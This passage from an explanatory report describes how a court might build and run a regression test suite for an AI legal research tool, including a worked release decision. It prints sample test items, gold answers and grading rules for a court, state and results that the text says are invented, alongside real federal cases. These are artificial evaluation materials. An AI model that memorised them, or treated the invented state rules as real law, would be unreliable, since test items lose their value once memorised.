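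A better predictor of difficulty seems to be whether the checker has the information needed to see the failure. Checking a quotation's pincite requires page numbers, which a court can buy. A lawyer can write the list of required cases, and testers can save the intermediate steps of a long task. But no extra information would produce a gold answer to a close question of judgement, so a court can leave the conclusion ungraded and test whether the tool states the governing rule correctly and includes each side's best authority.

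### Whether better models make the problem go away

Many of the error rates in the seven cases come from old models, and the best current models invent far less. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests AI agents on 120 law-firm tasks, such as reviewing contracts before a merger, and checks their work against the source documents. The leading system, Astra for Law 6.2, was released in November 2026 and averages 0.03 serious hallucinations per task, or about four across the 120 tasks.

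Yet it meets every criterion on only 20.8% of tasks, although it meets 94.4% of the criteria individually. Even if each of those four hallucinations caused a different task to fail, they would explain only about three percentage points of the shortfall. Nearly all of the rest comes from unmet criteria, which could be omissions or mistakes. These tasks start from a set of documents, so the scores don't carry over to court research, but they suggest that incomplete work is now a bigger problem than hallucination for the best systems.

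Models with similar overall scores can also fail in very different ways:

| Model | Meets every criterion, with no serious hallucination | Criteria met | Serious hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

All four models ran at their maximum reasoning settings. If a vendor switched from GPT-6 Astra to Muse Spark 1.3, the overall score would barely change, but users would get documents that were more complete and had over 50 times as many serious hallucinations.

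Models have improved at legal research, but unevenly. On the *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard of 5 November 2026, the best model answered 55.8% of the 208 private questions fully correctly. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original paper, scored 43.8% on the same questions. But some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 answered 115 questions correctly and Opus 5.5 answered 105, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 100 and GPT-6 Sol only 60, a fall too large to be chance, however many questions both models answered correctly. The later GPT-6.1 Sol answered 80.

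The model may not be the only cause of that fall. GPT-6 Sol used less than half as many tokens per question as GPT-5.6 Sol and may have run on a lower reasoning setting. The cause would matter little to a court, because a vendor can change the model and the setting in the same update.

As tools improve, some regressions will become harder to find. A modest test suite can detect a doubling of the failure rate in a tool that fails one time in five, but will probably miss a doubling in a tool that fails one time in a hundred. Users who have come to trust the tool are also less likely to notice the errors themselves.

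## A worked suite and release decision for a court research tool

The court, its state, the state's laws, the vendor and all the test results in this section are invented, but the federal cases in the test items are real.

A state appellate court uses an AI tool to answer research questions, draft parts of opinions and write memos. The clerk's office also uses the tool's deadline function to tell callers how long they have to file. On 2 November 2026 the vendor announces that a new language model will become the default on 4 January 2027. The court can keep the old version until 31 March, and its contract lets it test both in the meantime.

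### Choosing the 300 items

| Group | Items | Graded runs on each version | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled-case questions | 90 | 5 | A model, with lawyers checking a sample |
| Statutory questions | 80 | 5 | A program or model, with lawyers checking a sample |
| Drafting tasks | 60 | 1 | Programs for the citations, lawyers for what software can't settle |
| False-premise and out-of-scope questions | 40 | 5 | A model, with lawyers checking a sample |
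| Open research memos | 30 | 1 | Two lawyers |

Settled cases get the most items because they most resemble the staff's everyday questions and are easy to grade. They are also harder than they seem. Magesh and colleagues found high hallucination rates on general research questions, and slightly higher rates on questions about particular jurisdictions or recent changes in the law.

Statutes come next because the two commercial tools that Afane and colleagues tested did badly on them. One listed 41 states as departing from the federal definition of an employer, although those states copy its thresholds. The court therefore uses 20 of its 80 statutory questions to ask whether state law matches federal law. The right answer is yes for half of them. Another 20 are about filing deadlines, where one wrong answer can end an appeal.

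Sixty drafting tasks should produce about 600 citations, based on the roughly 11 per document in Liu and colleagues' ChatGPT tests. Fabrication is rare in a good tool, so fewer citations would reveal little about it.

The court gives 40 items to false premises and questions outside the tool's scope because other tests have neglected them. Alaska's team, for example, cut every out-of-scope question from its short list. The 40 items form 20 pairs, each with one question where the tool should correct the user or decline to answer, and one that it should answer normally. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this kind of balance. When Anthropic tested web search in its chatbot, it used some questions that needed a search and some that didn't, because testing only the first kind can produce a system that searches for almost everything.

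Memos are the best test of whether the tool leaves out important authority, but they take lawyers so long to write and grade that the court has time for only 30. Two lawyers grade each memo because even experts differ. In *Legal Research Bench*, lawyers agreed 87.9% of the time on whether a whole answer passed.

Is 300 enough? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that answers this. With *n* items, the smallest change that a suite will detect four times out of five is about 2.8 × √(*v*/*n*), where *v* is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the versions. If 16% of the items change from pass to fail or the reverse, *v* is about 0.16. The court can then detect:

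- a change of about 6.5 percentage points across all 300 items
- a change of about 12.5 points in the 80 statutory questions
- a change of about 20 points in the 30 memos

A suite of this size will therefore miss small declines, especially within a group. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, and few courts have the resources to write that many.

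### One record from each group

The first table shows three short questions. The two federal ones come from errors that Magesh and his co-authors saw. Lexis+ AI wrongly answered that all private telephone-marketing suits belong in state court, and Ask Practical Law AI answered as if the false claim about Justice Ginsburg were true.

| Field | Settled case | Statute | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|
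| Question | Can someone bring a private suit under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in federal court, or only in state court? | A trial court entered judgment in a civil case on 14 September 2026. The loser asked it to reconsider on 21 September, and it refused on 6 October. What is the last day to file a notice of appeal? | Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in *Obergefell v. Hodges*? |
| Gold answer | In either | 14 October 2026, because a motion to reconsider does not extend the 30 days | She didn't. She joined the majority |
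| Authority | *Mims v. Arrow Financial Services*, 565 U.S. 368 (2012) | State Appellate Rules 4(a) and 4(d) (invented) | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 576 U.S. 644 (2015) |
| Jurisdiction | Federal law | The court's own state | US Supreme Court |
| As-of date | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Grading rule | Pass only if the answer allows both courts and cites *Mims* | Pass only if the answer gives the exact date and cites Rule 4(d) | Pass only if the answer corrects the mistake; record "nothing found" separately, as a refusal |
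| Harm from an error | Moderate | Serious | Minor |
| Query mode | All jurisdictions | Own state only | All jurisdictions |
| Paired item | None | The same dates with no motion to reconsider | Why did Chief Justice Roberts dissent in *Obergefell*? |

The two longer items have no single correct text, so the gold answer lists what any good response must contain.

| Field | Drafting task | Research memo |
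|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft the section of an opinion that sets out when police may search a car after arresting its driver. Cite about ten authorities. | A tenant stopped paying rent because the heating failed, and the landlord wants to evict her. Must she deposit the unpaid rent with the court before she can raise the heating as a defence? |
| Gold answer | Police may search if the driver is unsecured and within reach of the passenger compartment, or if they reasonably believe the car contains evidence of the crime behind the arrest | The point is unsettled. Two other appellate districts in the state disagree, and the state supreme court has not decided it |
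| Authority | *Arizona v. Gant*, 556 U.S. 332 (2009), and the leading state decision (invented) | The eviction statute and the leading decision from each district (invented) |
| Jurisdiction | Federal and state constitutional law | The court's own state |
| As-of date | 10 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 |
| Grading rule | Fail for any fabricated or misgrounded citation, altered quotation or missing required authority; record a wrong page separately | Pass only if the memo reports the disagreement and gives the statute and both decisions; ignore which side it prefers |
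| Harm from an error | Moderate | Moderate |
| Query mode | Own state and US Supreme Court | Own state only |
| Paired item | None | None |

Two lawyers check each record before it enters the suite. Anthropic considers an item good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on an answer. If the court's lawyers reach different verdicts, they rewrite the question or the grading rule.

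### Running the old and new versions

1. **Recheck the law.** A lawyer confirms every gold answer and updates its as-of date. The lawyers leave out any item whose law is about to change.

2. **Freeze the settings.** The court records each version's model name, reasoning level, prompt version and query mode, and keeps them fixed during the run. Reasoning level matters because vendors adjust it separately from the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered the default level in its programming tool to make it faster. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. The court also leaves the temperature where its staff have it, since Miller warns that lowering it to reduce noise can change the behaviour being tested.

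3. **Run both versions on the same day.** Each of the 210 short questions goes to each version five times, in a new session every time. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with one Claude model passed every test one day and failed one the next.

4. **Run the old version against itself.** The court puts the short questions to the old version another five times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same check.

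5. **Grade without version names.** A clerk removes anything that identifies the version and shuffles the answers. The same lawyer grades both versions' answers to an item. The model grader has already passed a comparison with the court's lawyers.

6. **Settle disputes.** When a grader thinks a gold answer is wrong, a lawyer who did not write the item reads the sources and decides. The court then regrades both versions.

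7. **List the changes.** The final list gives every new failure and new pass, with both answers side by side.

The suite uses five runs because more would reduce the variance in the average score only modestly. In an example of Miller's where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, five runs remove 53% of that variance, and an unlimited number would remove 67%.

A short question passes if at least four of its five answers pass. Deadline questions need all five, because a caller hears only one answer. Even a tool that gets a deadline right 90% of the time will pass all five runs only 59% of the time.

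Drafts and memos get only one graded run because grading them takes a lot of reading. A changed grade on these tasks is therefore weaker evidence, so the lawyers rerun each new failure before judging it.

### What it costs in lawyers' time

| Work for one comparison | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck gold answers | 300 items | 6 | 30 |
| Read a sample of machine-graded answers | 210 answers | 4 | 14 |
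| Check citations that software can't settle | 400 citations | 4 | 27 |
| Grade both versions' memos, two lawyers each | 120 readings | 30 | 60 |
| Review new failures and new passes | 48 items | 30 | 24 |
| Settle disputes | 20 items | 30 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **165** |

That is about four weeks' work for one lawyer. The memos make up a tenth of the items but take more than a third of the time.

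The minutes are assumptions. Yang and colleagues recorded typical times of about 5 to 12 minutes on three legal research tasks, but those tasks had only two to six grading criteria. The court's memos are longer and the lawyers must open the sources, so half an hour seems more realistic. The 48 in the table is the number of items that changed in this example, and a court planning ahead would have to guess that number.

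Writing the suite takes much longer. Suppose a settled-case or statutory question takes two hours, including the second lawyer's check, a drafting task takes three, a false-premise or out-of-scope question takes one, and a memo takes four. The total is 680 hours, or 17 weeks for one lawyer. A court without that much time could start with the 20 deadline questions and 30 others. Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start.

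### The release rule

The chief judge signs the rule before anyone runs the new version:

1. The new version's drafts must contain no fabricated citations. If the lookup can't find a case, a lawyer searches a second database before calling it fabricated.
2. No group's passes may fall by more than 5% of its items. If one does, the court runs that group again and decides whether the fall is real.
3. A lawyer reviews every new failure. If the error is serious and happens again on a rerun, the new version may not answer that kind of question.

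An error is serious if it could cost someone a legal right, their freedom or their money before anyone is likely to notice it.

The three conditions are separate so that a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the same structure for software that reads financial documents. A system has to reach a required overall score and stay within an error limit for each critical field, such as the amount or the currency. The process owner sets those limits in advance.

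The second condition triggers another look instead of a rejection because the groups are small. If the two versions were equally good and 48 items changed, spread evenly across the five groups, at least one group would break the 5% limit by chance about half the time.

The first condition is also strict. A tool that fabricates only one citation in 1,000 has a 45% chance of fabricating at least one in a sample of 600 and therefore failing. The court accepts this because a single invented case in an opinion would do so much damage.

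### The results

| Group | Items | Old version passes | New failures | New passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled cases | 90 | 85 | 3 | 4 | 86 |
| Statutes: filing deadlines | 20 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Statutes: everything else | 60 | 48 | 2 | 9 | 55 |
| Drafting | 60 | 51 | 3 | 6 | 54 |
| False premise and out of scope | 40 | 36 | 2 | 3 | 37 |
| Memos | 30 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 17 |
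| **Total** | **300** | **252** | **21** | **27** | **258** |

The new version passes six more items than the old one, and its drafts contain no fabricated citations. Four of the five groups improve. The statutory group falls from 66 passes to 64, which is within its allowed drop of four. If a court considered only the first two conditions, it would release the update.

The third condition blocks the release. The new version fails nine of the 18 deadline questions that the old one passed, and its improvement on other statutes hides most of that drop. In all nine, it applies the federal rule that certain motions after judgment restart the time to appeal, but the state has no such rule. On the example item, it gives 5 November as the last day instead of 14 October. Someone who relied on that answer could file 22 days late and lose the appeal.

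Chance is an unlikely explanation. When the court ran the old version against itself, results changed on only four of the 210 short questions, compared with 32 between the old and new versions. The tool also failed the nine deadline questions on all five runs.

In a table with enough rows, one will look bad by chance. Nine new failures with no new passes give a p-value of about 0.004 on the paired test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison in the analysis, including those the user might not have reported. With six rows in the table, the simplest version of that correction multiplies 0.004 by six, giving about 0.02, so the fall still looks real.

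The lawyers rate none of the other 12 new failures as serious. For example, two answers about settled cases leave out a later decision that narrowed the rule, and three drafts cite a real case for something it did not hold. The court's staff should catch these errors because they read every cited case before an opinion goes out, whereas nobody checks a deadline that a clerk reads out over the phone.

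Both versions failed another 21 items. The lawyers should recheck the gold answers for those items too, because Anthropic has found that when a strong model fails a task every time, the task is often broken.

### What zero fabrications in 600 citations proves

If the 600 citations were independent, the 95% upper bound on the fabrication rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/600), or about 0.5%. The result is therefore consistent with a tool that never invents a case or one that does so in one of every 200 citations. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the court would need 2,995 citations without a fabrication.

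The real bound is higher because the 600 citations are clustered in only 60 drafts. Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test. With ten citations per draft and an assumed correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same draft, the 600 citations provide about as much information as 162 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.8%.

Counting documents avoids guessing the correlation. None of the 60 drafts contains a fabrication, so the upper bound on the share of drafts with at least one is 4.9%. A court that produces 1,000 such drafts a year could still get up to 49 with an invented case.

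Looking up every citation in every draft before a judge reads it would help more than a larger sample would. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary software. Showing by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure, but if a proof covers most of the program, only the rest needs testing. For the court, an automated lookup can confirm most citations, so a lawyer has to find only the few that the database lacks.

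### The decision

Accepting the new version would break the release rule, and the overall result gives the court little reason to make an exception. With 27 new passes and 21 new failures, the p-value is about 0.47, so the six-item gain could easily be chance. Even a clear gain would not justify the deadline errors, because better memos in other cases would not help a person who has lost the right to appeal.

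**Refusing the new version altogether** would be too cautious. On the 280 items that aren't about deadlines, passes rise from 234 to 249. That gain is probably real, though leaving out the worst results makes any product look better. The old version will also become unavailable on 31 March, and if the court refuses the new one, staff may turn to public chatbots the court hasn't tested.

**Accepting the new version with the deadline function switched off** is a possible compromise. Staff would go back to the printed table of deadlines, which would be a minor inconvenience. But people could still ask the tool about deadlines without using that function, so the court tests the new version again with the function off. It uses the 20 deadline questions and ten indirect ones, such as "The judge refused to reconsider last week. Is it worth her finding a lawyer for an appeal?" The tool declines all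 20 direct questions and refers the user to the clerk's table, but it answers four of the ten indirect questions using the federal rule.

If the court stays on the old version, it goes without slightly better research for a few months, but it keeps a tool that gets 18 of the 20 deadline questions right and whose weaknesses the staff know.

The court stays on the old version for now. It would have turned off the deadline function instead if the switch had worked. It could also ask the vendor to send only deadline questions to the old model, much as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tried sending risky questions back to an earlier model. But that filter would probably miss the indirect questions too.

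The old version is only a temporary solution, so the court tells the vendor that the new version applies the federal rule on motions after judgment, without sharing the test items. It will test the vendor's repair on 1 March.

| Result on 1 March | Decision |
|---|---|
| The new version passes the deadline questions, and the rest of the suite still meets the release rule | Accept it |
| It still fails on deadlines but declines all the direct and indirect questions when the function is off | Accept it with the function off |
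| It still gives wrong deadlines with the function off | Refuse it, and use ordinary legal databases from 1 April |

The March test includes 20 new deadline questions from the reserve set, which the vendor has never seen. If the vendor has fixed only the questions in its logs, the new version should fail about half of these, and its chance of passing all 20 would be about one in a million. Passing all 20 would not prove the tool safe, because the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 14%, so clerks should keep checking every deadline against the rule.

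### Keeping the suite useful

The first change adds deadlines to the release rule as a sixth group, with no new failures allowed. The ten indirect questions join the suite because they revealed something the original 300 items did not.

The best source of new test items is the tool's own mistakes. When staff report a wrong answer, a lawyer checks that it was wrong under the law at the time and that the same kind of question could come up again. An error caught before it did harm counts too, but a network failure or a mistyped date does not. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* recommends that the team responsible for an incident write the test for it. Here that would be the clerk or lawyer who dealt with the wrong answer. They remove the parties' names and change the facts slightly, so that the vendor can't fix the item by matching its wording.

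**Retired items.** The court retires an item when it duplicates another, when it has become public, when two lawyers can no longer agree on the answer, or when the law has changed and no useful question about the change remains. It does not retire an item just because every version passes it. Anthropic advises that a regression suite should have a pass rate close to 100%, since any fall then suggests that something has broken. Items that every version fails are less useful. If their gold answers are right, the court moves them to a separate list and runs them once a year.

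**Reserve items.** The court keeps 60 items outside the main 300, including the 20 deadline questions for the March test. Writing the 60 items adds about a fifth to the cost of the suite. NIST, the US government's standards institute, also runs a testing programme with data that developers cannot see. The reserve items stop being secret once the court runs them on the vendor's servers, so it uses them only when a release decision depends on a repair. The used items then move into the main suite, and the lawyers write replacements.

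*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a regression suite after any change to the model, prompts or search ranking, and after major changes to the documents. Even a one-line prompt change can cause a regression. Anthropic once told its programming tool to keep most final responses to 100 words. Several weeks of tests showed no regressions, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one measure, and the company removed the instruction. For small changes like this, the court can run the 210 short questions and skip the memos.

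| When | What the court does |
|---|---|
| Every week | Reruns ten items that have always passed, and logs wrong answers that staff report |
| Every month | Turns confirmed errors into items, and corrects items after citator alerts |
| Before any update | Rechecks items with alerts or as-of dates more than six months old, then runs both versions |
| After each decision | Replaces used reserve items and gives the suite a new version number |
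| Every year | Compares the mix of items with the questions staff asked, removes duplicates and checks the model grader against lawyers |

One named lawyer should be responsible for this schedule. Otherwise, the as-of dates will fall behind first, and the suite will start marking answers based on old law as correct.
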